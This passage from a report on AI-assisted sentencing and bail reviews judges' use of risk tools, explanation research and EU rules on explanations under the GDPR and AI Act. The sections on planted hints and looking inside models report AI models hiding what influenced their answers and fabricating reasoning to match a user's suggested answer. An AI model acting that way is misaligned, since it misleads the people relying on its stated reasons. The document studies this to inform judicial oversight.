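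A defendant should not win an appeal for being likeable, but under sentencing law, judges should consider some of the facts that make people sympathetic, such as remorse or a dependent relative. GPT-4o might ignore these facts, as it ignored sympathy in the appeal, or it might count them because a guideline lists them. The experiment doesn't show which it would do. It also doesn't show that language models are generally indifferent to who the parties are, given how much company prestige affected the awards in Liu's study.

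The experiment offers some support for models' stated reasons, which can be at least as close to the real cause of a decision as a person's. If GPT-4o wrote an opinion that relied on precedent, it would be citing something that affected its decisions, whereas a judge who wrote the same opinion might have been moved mostly by sympathy.

### Planting a hidden influence

The most direct way to test whether a model reports what influenced it is to plant the influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to A when it saw the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering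 mentioned the hint.

Averaged over the kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a judge should not assume that a thorough explanation is a candid one.

Both models are old, and exam questions are very different from sentencing, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a court's software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that such results make written reasoning look less informative than it is. When a clue was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing, the model's reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the clue.

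That is a fair defence of written reasoning for some purposes, such as spotting an elaborate plan, but it is weaker for sentencing, where the worrying influences are simple. A model can drift towards the 36 months the prosecutor asked for, or add a month because the defendant is foreign, without several paragraphs of working. The judge will also often see only the finished remarks, without the working.

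Some influence from the parties is proper. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, start from the premise that legal decisions have to respond to the arguments of the opposing sides. A prosecutor's argument, backed by evidence, that the robber planned the crime carefully may justify a longer suggested term, but merely naming a high number does not. Liu cites 2025 research that found anchoring in language models too, so it is worth testing whether the number alone changes the suggested term.

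A court could adapt the hint experiment by giving a model the robber's papers 100 times with a prosecutor's demand for 24 months and 100 times with a demand for 36, changing nothing else. Suppose the average suggestions were 28 and 33 months, and only ten of the 200 drafts mentioned the demand. The judge would then know not to treat a draft's failure to mention the demand as evidence that the demand had no effect. She still could not tell how much the demand had affected the draft in front of her. Liu's study of the doctor and the receptionist also measured outcomes, but not whether the models' explanations acknowledged the thief's occupation.

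### Whether sound reasons are enough

If the judge checks the draft remarks, agrees with every sentence and adopts them as her own, then on the looser view of judicial candour it doesn't matter that they are wrong about what determined the model's figure. The reasons have to be good, and the judge has to be willing to take responsibility for them. A judge may likewise accept a good argument from a defence lawyer without asking whether the lawyer believes it. Many judges also have law clerks who draft opinions for them, and a clerk who knows the result in advance may write towards it just as a model does.

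In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman question whether a judge who does not draft her own opinion is really deciding at all. Lawyers have traditionally thought that a judge does much of her analysis while writing, because she knows others will examine and contest the result. The paper also quotes James Grimmelmann and colleagues, who argue that a judgment gets its authority partly from the social practices around it, not just from looking like a reasoned opinion.

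The objection from writing also applies to clerks, and courts have long used clerks. A more serious problem is that the draft would support 24 months about as well as 30, as would the paragraphs a judge might write to fit a number on her screen. The extra six months may have come from the prosecutor's demand or from chance. Posner said in his lecture that in a close case, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A defendant could reasonably want a human to decide the last six months of his sentence, so that the decision can be argued about.

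So the looser view works fairly well for the considerations in a draft but poorly for the prison term it proposes. The judge could keep the considerations and work out the term from the guideline herself, but she has already seen "30 months" and may have anchored on it. It would be safer to ask the model to set out the arguments on each side without proposing a term.

Some judges decide on the outcome first and then ask a language model to justify it. Nielsen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges worked this way. An advantage is that the model had no chance to anchor the decision. But its arguments always supported that decision, so judges could easily overlook any errors that favoured it. The practice also removes a check on the judge's reasoning. A judge who tries to explain a 30-month sentence herself may find that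 she can't and change her mind. She is less likely to discover the problem if she asks a model, because it will nearly always produce some argument for the sentence.

The judge has to check the draft, and it is easy to confuse checking a reason with being persuaded by it. Checking means comparing the text with something outside it that might show it is wrong. She looks at the robber's record to confirm that he has two previous convictions, and opens the guideline to confirm that the weapon belongs in the category the draft assumes. But she can be persuaded just by reading the draft. Posner notes that AI systems write polished opinions that people can find hard to tell from human ones, so good writing gives her little help in telling a sound draft from a weak one.

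Omissions are harder to check because nothing in the draft shows what is missing. If the model had left out the disabled sister, the judge would notice only if she remembered the sister from the hearing or reread the file. With about the same effort, she could list the points that mattered herself, preferably before opening the draft.

She could also test her reaction by asking the model for equally careful remarks supporting sentences of 18 and 42 months. If all three drafts convince her, finding the first one convincing was no evidence that 30 months was right.

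Nielsen and colleagues partly blame chat programs, which show one answer from one model and so hide how much answers vary. They want software that makes it easy to compare many answers and keep a record of them. The federal appeal judge Kevin Newsom did something like this in U.S. v. Deleon (2024), where he asked several models a question of statutory interpretation and looked for a "common core" in their answers. A sentencing judge who saw ten drafts ranging from 24 to 36 months would at least know that the facts did not require a sentence of 30. If all ten gave 30, she would know that the model was stable, but it could be making the same mistake every time.

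Judges' checks on a model's draft may be least reliable in hard cases. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that judges will turn to language models in these cases rather than routine ones, and that the models may be more likely to fail in them. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, accept that a human judge's ability to supervise an AI clerk is limited, and investigate whether requiring the clerk to reason from established legal doctrine restrains it. Such a requirement would at least give the judge something outside the draft to compare it with. At sentencing, though, doctrine often determines which facts count but not how many months they should add or subtract.

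### Looking inside the model

Researchers can learn about influences on a model without relying on what it writes. The model computes with long lists of numbers that change from step to step, and researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to particular concepts. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes. If it does, the pattern helped produce the output, whatever explanation the model gave.

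Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which gives the right answer but is not the method it had used.

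In another example, the researchers asked the model to find a cosine and multiply it by five, which it could not easily do, and told it that the user had got 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to find a value for the cosine that would produce it, then presented that value as a step towards the answer. A judge who types "I am thinking of 30 months" before asking for reasons might set off something similar, and the resulting remarks would look like independent confirmation of her figure.

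In principle, the same methods could help to find an unlawful influence on a suggested sentence. As with other software, a test that changes only the defendant's nationality in the papers can miss its influence, because his occupation or address may still reveal it. Researchers who found the internal pattern for nationality could suppress that pattern and see whether the suggested term became shorter. They might also find that the patterns for the weapon and the criminal record had mostly determined the term, in which case the judge could be more confident that the draft gave the real reasons for it.

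The 2025 study did not try anything like this on prison terms. Its methods gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse, whereas the papers in a robbery case may run to hundreds of pages. The methods also require access to the model's internal numbers. A court can get these if the developer has published them, but a court that uses a commercial chatbot would have to ask the company and might be refused, as Eric Loomis was when he sought details of COMPAS.

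## How judges respond to suggestions and explanations

Even a faithful explanation of a suggested sentence helps little if the judge misreads or disregards it. Researchers have to observe judges at work to learn how they respond to suggestions and explanations. They have done this more for bail than for sentencing, and mostly with scores that came without explanations.

### Eight judges and a hypothetical defendant

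Yacoby and colleagues asked eight sitting American state judges to think aloud while they decided whether to release invented defendants before trial. The judges had been on the bench for 16 years on average, and all worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). For each defendant, a judge saw the charge, risk factors, scores and a recommended release option, from A (the least restrictive) to F, and made a decision. The judge could then revise it after seeing counterfactuals, such as that the recommendation would have been less restrictive if the defendant had missed one court date instead of two. The sessions lasted about an hour and covered 4.4 cases on average.

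At first, the judges nearly always thought the hypothetical changes were real. One thought that the defendant now had only one missed court date. When a counterfactual added a pending charge, judges wanted to know what the charge was. Some did not know what to do when one change led to a stricter recommendation and another to a milder one, because both could not be true of the same man. Judges revised their decisions because of this misunderstanding, then returned to their original ones when the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed. One judge asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" In the end, the counterfactuals altered no decisions.

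After the first four judges, Yacoby and colleagues wondered whether their instructions were to blame. They gave the other four an interactive presentation on what counterfactuals meant and how a judge might use them. All four could then summarise the idea correctly, but when given a case, they behaved much as the first four had.

One judge did see a use for the counterfactuals. The judge said that if a single small change moved the recommendation several steps, it would raise questions about the mathematics behind the PSA. The researchers had hoped for this reaction, but the judge also thought such a jump might mean the original recommendation was not restrictive enough. A sign that the tool was unreliable could therefore have led to harsher treatment of the defendant.

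### Why legal training may get in the way

Judges are used to counterfactuals. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the claimant would still have been hurt if the defendant had been more careful. Yacoby and colleagues think this training explains the confusion. Courts imagine a change in what somebody did in the events under dispute, while the researchers' counterfactuals changed the defendant's criminal history, which he could no longer do anything about. The judges saw a defendant with a different record as a different person from the one they had to decide about.

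Another of their examples fits this account less well. In an employment discrimination case, a court may ask whether a manager would have made the same decision if the worker had been of another race. The question changes a fact about the worker, not something she did, and its aim is to learn about the manager. A counterfactual about the PSA has the same structure, with the software in the manager's place. So judges might cope better with an explanation worded as a question about what the software would have done, such as "Would it have recommended release for this man without his old conviction?"

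Sentencing may also suit counterfactuals better than bail does. A judge who takes a third off for a guilty plea has first worked out what sentence the same defendant would have received without the plea. She might find it natural to ask what the software would have suggested without it too.

The study included only eight judges, some of whom the researchers found through other participants. No real defendant's liberty was at stake, and people are often poor at describing their own reasoning. The judges reacted very similarly, so the result probably didn't come from one or two confused individuals. But they all saw the same layout, which may have been confusing. Yacoby and colleagues call for larger experiments, and for tools that let a judge ask about a particular change instead of giving her a list.

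### A randomised trial at bail hearings

The best evidence on whether a suggestion changes decisions comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the study as, to its authors' knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation in a random half of first hearings after arrest. The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which releases the person without payment, and cash bail.

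Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of those in the trial:

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
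| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When judges saw the recommendation, their decisions matched it in 75.5% of cases (the sum of the first two rows). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put this figure at 70%, but that is the rate for cases in which the judge had not seen the recommendation. Most of the agreement was therefore not caused by the recommendation. Showing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, which removed nearly a fifth of the disagreements. The Malaysian figure of one third was reported without a comparison to cases in which judges had not seen the recommendation.

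To test whether decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. A judge might give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again, or demand cash from someone who would have behaved without it. The second kind can't be observed directly, but random assignment lets researchers compare how often it occurs in the two groups. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the same unknown number in each would behave if released on a signature bond. If 60 people in one group get a signature bond and behave, and only 57 in the other do, then three more people in the second group had to pay needlessly.

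Neither kind of error changed significantly when the judge saw the recommendation, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime.

The final results were similar. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were linked to new criminal activity before their cases ended, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

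Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County. Bail decisions may also have had little effect on behaviour, since Danser and colleagues estimate that they made a difference for only about 5% of people. If so, even a perfect judge with a perfect forecast could not have achieved much, and the result is not evidence that judges used the tool badly.

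Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following every recommendation from the tool would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' own decisions did. They got a similar result when they gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have surpassed, and asked it to decide.

The PSA is close to a glass box, since its points are public and its reports list the person's risk factors. The trial therefore shows that a court can adopt a readable tool without making measurably better decisions. It does not show whether readability helped, because no group of judges received the same scores from a tool whose workings were hidden.

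### Judges who do better by departing

When a judge departs from a recommendation, she may correct the tool's mistake or make one of her own. Angelova and colleagues, whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, tried to distinguish the two by comparing 62 bail judges who received cases at random. Some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations would have.

The researchers then collected facts from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant lived out of state. The more successful judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this did not predict misconduct particularly well. The pattern is only suggestive because there were so few judges.

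A judge may not need to know how the algorithm calculated its score to depart from it for a good reason. She could see from a list of its inputs that the aggravating circumstances were not included. But she could also see from the list that the out-of-state address was left out, and that would sound like an equally good reason. An appeal court could find either reason sensible. Someone has to check what happened to many defendants to discover that one of these factors predicts little.

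### Departures in Virginia sentencing

Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines, according to *Judging Risk*, an article on how the state's judges use it. The state did this to allow alternative sentences for the lowest-risk drug and property offenders. The tool is advisory, so judges can ignore it.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges did not ignore the risk assessment. An earlier version of the paper reports that defendants with low scores got shorter sentences and those with high scores got longer ones. The state had explicitly told judges that risk assessment was supposed to reduce the prison population, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson that HDSI (2021), Harvard's data science initiative, published. There was no net reduction, and Stevenson and Doleac detected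 no gain in public safety.

Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. They were lenient to young defendants, even though youth carries a high risk of reoffending. Defendants' jobs and marital status also predicted more lenient departures. Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same score. A simulation, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call tentative, suggests that strictly following the recommendations would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending.

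A judge could openly defend the leniency to young defendants by citing their immaturity, but she could not defend a longer sentence by citing race and would be unlikely to give it as her reason. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the racial difference may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group. Some of it might come from facts that the judges knew and the researchers did not. Either way, the pattern appears only when someone compares many defendants. According to Stevenson's abstract, the scores themselves also had racial disparities.

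Judges appeared to use the tool's scores less over time. This counts against the fear that judges grow more dependent on software as they get used to it. The decline does not show whether they found the scores unhelpful or went back to old habits.

### Pennsylvania judges who ignored the tool

Pennsylvania judges hardly used their sentencing tool. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people who worked in the state's criminal courts, including 15 judges in five counties. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced in July 2020, and neither could remember a case in which it affected what they did. The state sentencing commission's own data are consistent with this.

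The instrument adds up points, to a maximum of 18, for facts such as age and previous convictions. An earlier version would have shown judges the score and how it compared with other people's. After years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias, the commission removed both. Judges now see only "Additional Information" if the person's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to find out more, usually by ordering a pre-sentence report, which might help the judge identify people who could be given an alternative to prison.

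The judges most often ignored this message because it was no use to them. They already had habits for when to order a report, and none wanted to change them. Nearly half did not find the reports themselves helpful, since in many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks because of a computer program.

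Many judges also knew little about the instrument. Several asked Pruss to show them where its recommendation appeared on the sentencing form. One didn't believe that the county used such a tool and called a supervising judge during the interview. Nearly all of them had at least one mistaken belief about the instrument, such as that it displayed risk scores.

Objections to risk assessment in general were usually secondary. About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity. Others mentioned racial bias, or thought that experienced judges did better without help. One judge said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Yet most accepted the sentencing guidelines, and many wanted more data, including which sentences reduce reoffending and how the instrument reached its result. Even the strongest supporters of other risk tools saw little use for this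 one.

Pruss concludes that distrust of algorithms does not explain the judges' behaviour, and that the instrument's design, local habits and poor communication explain it better. Her sample was small, and only 17% of the judges she approached took part. She expects those who agreed knew more about risk tools than most judges. If so, judges elsewhere may use the instrument even less.

The commission's compromise withheld the score to avoid prejudicing judges, but this left them with a suggestion they could not interpret. "Additional Information" may mean that a defendant is unusually safe or unusually dangerous. A judge who guesses wrong could treat a low-risk defendant as a threat.

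### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without weighing other information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that the evidence so far does not suggest judges rely too much on algorithmic tools. Judges often depart from the tools' recommendations, and in Virginia the tools' effect weakened over time. Laboratory studies, which use members of the public, also find modest effects. In one, participants changed their predictions after seeing algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases.

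This is good evidence that judges don't simply obey a score, but weaker evidence that they weigh each score carefully, because an average can combine cases where the judge ignored the tool with cases where she deferred to it too readily. One judge in Yacoby and colleagues' study described something similar, accepting the recommendation when a score was at either end of the PSA scale and going back to the individual risk factors only for scores in the middle. This judge would have been less likely to look for a clerk's mistake that raised a defendant's score to 6 than one that raised it to 4.

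Another judge in the study believed that the court had asked judges to defer to the PSA so that researchers could evaluate it. One of the researchers, who had attended the training, remembered the trainers saying that judges kept their discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it. Judges can evidently interpret even a statement that they have discretion as an instruction to defer.

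Judges may also follow advice more readily when it suits them. According to Pruss, judges in Kentucky ignored lenient bail recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white defendants, so a tool meant to reform bail increased racial disparities in release. Counting how often judges followed the tool would not reveal this. Asking them would not reveal it either, because people tend to underestimate how much algorithmic advice affects them.

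### Why a suggested term may have more pull

The low uptake of risk scores does not show that judges would also disregard a suggested prison term. A judge who reads that the robber's risk is 8 out of 10 still has to convert this into months, and the score gives her no way to do so. A suggestion of 30 months is already a sentence she could impose. The numbers that raised or lowered sentences in the anchoring experiments were also in months or years.

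A judge who thinks that sentences should depend only on what offenders deserve can also reject a risk score on principle. Such a judge would find it harder to reject a term computed from past sentences, because the judges who passed those sentences were weighing what offenders deserved too. The Pennsylvania judges had even less to influence them, since their screens showed neither a score nor a term.

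Uptake figures can also miss part of a suggested term's influence. Suppose ten judges would each have given the robber 24 months, but each gives 26 after seeing a suggestion of 30. None followed the suggestion, so its uptake is zero, yet it added two months to every sentence. A bail recommendation has less room for partial influence when the judge is choosing between a signature bond and cash bail, because a judge who becomes more worried may still make the same choice.

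The PSA trial partly supports the opposite view. Its judges received a recommended course of action as well as scores, and agreement still rose by only 5.6 points. But the recommendation was a type of release to accept or reject, not a number of months to adjust. A court could measure how much a suggested term influences judges by showing it in a random half of cases, then comparing the two groups' average sentences and the share of sentences that match the suggestion.

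### Explanations, reliance and trust

An explanation ought to help a judge follow good suggestions and reject bad ones. In the experiments that Yacoby and colleagues review, explanations often failed to help people assess the quality of an algorithm's advice. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can increase people's trust in recommendations even when the recommendations are wrong, as did Jacobs and colleagues in a study of clinicians choosing antidepressants. Lai and Tan, who studied deception detection rather than sentencing, found that trust can rise even when the explanation misrepresents how the algorithm works.

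Trusting a tool more can make a judge's decisions worse even if the tool is usually right. Suppose it recommends either release or cash bail in 100 cases and is right in 80. A judge working alone would reject 20 of its recommendations, of which 8 are right and 12 are wrong, so she would decide 12 of those 20 cases correctly. If an explanation persuades her to accept all 20 recommendations, she decides only 8 correctly. Accepting more recommendations improves her decisions only if most of the additional ones are right.

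These experiments do not settle what would happen at sentencing. Most of the earlier research involved members of the public, and the eight PSA judges seemed unmoved by explanations. It is also harder to tell whether a judge was right to rely on a suggestion, because no later event shows that 30 months was the right sentence. Researchers could get around this by planting something everyone would agree is a mistake, such as a conviction entered twice. They could then give some judges only the figure, some a post-hoc explanation and some the whole points table, and count how many in each group found the mistake. They would also need cases without mistakes, to check that the explanations had not merely made judges suspicious.

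### How people judge an explained decision

Yacoby and colleagues cite studies by Binns and colleagues and by Dodge and colleagues, which found that how an explanation is presented can affect whether people think an algorithmic decision is fair. A change in wording or layout might therefore make the same decision seem more or less fair to the robber.

Courts can already choose between different kinds of explanation. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* describes ADELE, a system developed for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict case outcomes. It gives users a general account of how it works but cannot explain a particular prediction. INACIA, a Brazilian system built on a language model, sorts cases by their legal merits and writes specific reasons for each result. A litigant might well prefer specific reasons because they address his own case, but they could be less faithful than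 a general account, since a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

A court that wanted to know whether an explanation was any good would therefore learn more by giving it to defence lawyers and seeing whether they found the mistake in time to tell the judge than by just asking defendants whether the decision felt fair. A clear and polite explanation could make the decision seem fairer to the robber while leaving him unaware that the software had counted someone else's conviction against him.

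## What the law requires a judge to explain

The robber may want to ask for an explanation of the software's figure of 30 months before the judge offers one. Her duty to give reasons entitles him to know why she passed the sentence, but the European rules on that duty do not specify whether she must disclose that she used an AI system. Two newer European Union laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, give people some rights to an explanation. Neither applies to an English court, so this report assumes for now that the robber is before a court in an EU member state.

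### When a sentence counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A prison sentence plainly has such effects. But the robber would have difficulty relying on the article, because a judge who looks at the software's suggestion and then makes up her own mind has not based her decision "solely" on automated processing.

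A judge's involvement must be more than a formality. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires the person overseeing a system to have the authority and competence to change its decision. A judge always has the authority, but her competence depends on things like how much time she has and what she knows about the system. If she has twenty cases to hear and the software's formula is secret, she may have too little time and knowledge. If she adopts the software's suggested term in nearly every case, a defendant could argue that the software is making the decision.

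In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That ruling may help him, because the 30 months might by analogy count as an automated decision even though the judge signs the sentence.

Even so, this is an odd way to protect defendants. The robber has a right to an explanation only if his judge hardly thought about the suggestion, and he can't prove that without knowing how she used it.

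The GDPR does not cover the authorities' use of personal data to prosecute offences or carry out criminal penalties, which comes under a separate directive from 2016. Like the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, the directive's rule applies only to "solely" automated ones. Rulings on the GDPR would therefore probably guide a sentencing court only by analogy.

### The ruling of 27 February 2025

Scholars long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Those who think it does infer the right from several articles and from a recital, a non-binding part of the law's preamble, which mentions an explanation of the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that there was no such right.

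The Court of Justice of the European Union has since described what people can demand. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the ruling, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing this finding asked the Court of Justice what the company must do in practice.

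The Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court added that it might be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise or intelligible explanation.

If the same standard applied to the robber, a printout of 12 + 4p + 10w − 6g + 3pw would fail it. The court might do better with a short statement like this:

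> The software used your two previous convictions, the weapon and your guilty plea. It would have suggested 16 months if you had no convictions, 14 if you had not shown a weapon, and 36 if you had not pleaded guilty.

He could check the facts in this statement, and his lawyer could see that the software had taken only six months off for the plea.

The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen quotes the words "actually applied" from paragraph 66 of the judgment. Those words could exclude some post-hoc explanations. For example, LIME's averaged figure for each conviction does not describe any principle in the robbery formula. A comparison made by running the software again shows what the software does, so it is less likely to be excluded.

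The ruling also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, national law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. Eric Loomis had no comparable procedure for getting a court to examine the COMPAS weights. At sentencing, though, the court might be the one refusing access, so another court would presumably have to weigh the interests.

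The customer wanted to challenge a credit assessment that had in practice decided the outcome. The robber also needs to challenge what the judge did with the 30 months, which the ruling does not require anyone to explain.

### Sentencing software under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to particular facts (point 8(a)). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's intended purpose.

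Software that suggests a term for a robbery seems to fit point 8(a), since it helps a judge apply sentencing law to the facts. A supplier might argue that the point covers only systems that also help with research, which a formula with three inputs does not do. The wording does not clearly rule out this argument. A recital excludes purely administrative tools, such as programs that remove names from judgments.

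The intended user matters too. According to another law firm, Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines exclude systems used by lawyers, who do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The robber's lawyer could therefore use similar software to prepare her argument, and the software would not be high-risk under point 8(a). An ordinary chatbot is harder to classify because its developer may never have intended judges to use it for sentencing, but a judge who asks it for a prison term is using it for the kind of task that point 8(a) describes.

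A supplier can also decide that its system is not high-risk after all, because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The consultancy Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that this exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A risk score almost certainly involves profiling, because it uses personal data to predict someone's behaviour. It is less certain that the robbery formula does, because it estimates the sentence a court would usually impose.

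### The right in Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that deployers base on a high-risk AI system's output. A judge can be a deployer, which means a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

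Article 86 comes closer than the GDPR to giving the robber what he needs, because it covers the decision as well as the software. The judge should already have given the main elements of her decision in her sentencing remarks, but she would also have to tell him whether she started from the system's 30 months, used it as a check or ignored it. In this one respect, Article 86 approaches the stricter view of judicial candour, although she, like Loomis's judge, can only report what she believes about the suggestion's influence.

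It is less clear how much the judge would have to explain about how the system works. Some scholars think an explanation of the system's role should include the data and the type of algorithm. The wording does not expressly require this, and a judge could plausibly satisfy the requirement by saying, "I used the suggestion to check a sentence I had already reached."

That answer could also defeat the claim. If she had already settled on 30 months, she might say that she did not decide "on the basis of" the software's output, so Article 86 did not apply. EU law, or national law that complies with it, can also restrict the right, and the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR takes precedence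 where it already provides the right.

### What the 2026 Omnibus did to Article 86

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, but it did not amend Article 86 or include it among the postponed provisions. Three dates matter for a court:

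| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | The classification rules and main duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including those in courts |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for compliance by suppliers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A fourth date, 2 August 2028, is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

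Article 113 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, sets the general date. On a simple reading, the robber has had a right to an explanation since August 2026, because the legislators specified which parts of the Act they were postponing, and Article 86 is in a different chapter from those parts.

The court could reply that Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and that the rule for deciding which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The robber's lawyer could answer that Annex III already lists the high-risk uses and clearly includes sentencing software.

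Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for him. As amended, it exempts suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems that were in service before the December 2027 date from the AI Act, unless someone significantly changes the system's design on or after that date. Any software a court is using in October 2026 went into service before then. Taken literally, this exempts the court from Article 86 for now, although the exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

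His lawyer's best response is probably to argue from the purpose of the delay. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, the delay was needed mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late and suppliers needed time. None of this applies to a judge, who can tell a defendant how she used a number without a technical standard. The argument is reasonable, but the wording against it is fairly clear.

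The Omnibus also exempts further copies of a system if the first copy was in service before the date and the design has not changed. A court that installs an old product in 2029 might therefore owe defendants no explanation under Article 86 for another year.

### Text drafted by a language model

Article 50(4) of the AI Act may apply if the judge takes her remarks from a language model. It requires deployers to disclose that AI generated a text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A published judgment might be such a text, since it shows how the courts apply the law. Article 50 has applied in general since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the Commission published guidelines on it in July.

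However, nobody has to disclose anything if a human has reviewed the text and some person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A judge who reads the draft and issues it as her own will usually meet both conditions. It is unclear whether correcting the spelling would count as review, or whether she must check that the draft is accurate. Uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime are also exempt.

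This exception makes sense for a newspaper, whose readers mainly want to know that an editor is responsible for the story. The robber also has an interest in knowing whether his 30-month sentence came from the model's draft, but Article 50(4) gives him no way to find out.

### Guidance for judges

Courts and international bodies have issued guidance that generally favours openness about AI but differs on how much judges should disclose. In a 2024 note, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice recommends that judges state explicitly whether generative AI contributed to the content or analysis of a decision. Canadian guidelines from the same year focus on the tools, which should be able to give understandable explanations of their output.

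The 2023 guidance for judges in England and Wales states that they are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. At least one legal commentary therefore seems to overstate the guidance in saying that it requires judges to disclose any use of generative AI.

The 2024 version of UNESCO's guidelines recommends the most disclosure. Under it, a judge should say when she uses AI tools and how they may affect the people in the case. She should also provide information on how the system works, how developers trained it, what information went into it and how far its output informed her decision. If she uses a language model, she should mark the passages it wrote, for example with quotation marks.

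Rules limited to generative AI would not cover the robbery formula. A judge could copy a 30-month sentence from the formula without disclosing it, while a colleague who asked a chatbot to shorten a paragraph would have to say so. UNESCO's broader approach avoids this because a judge has to say how the output affected her decision, whatever kind of software produced it.

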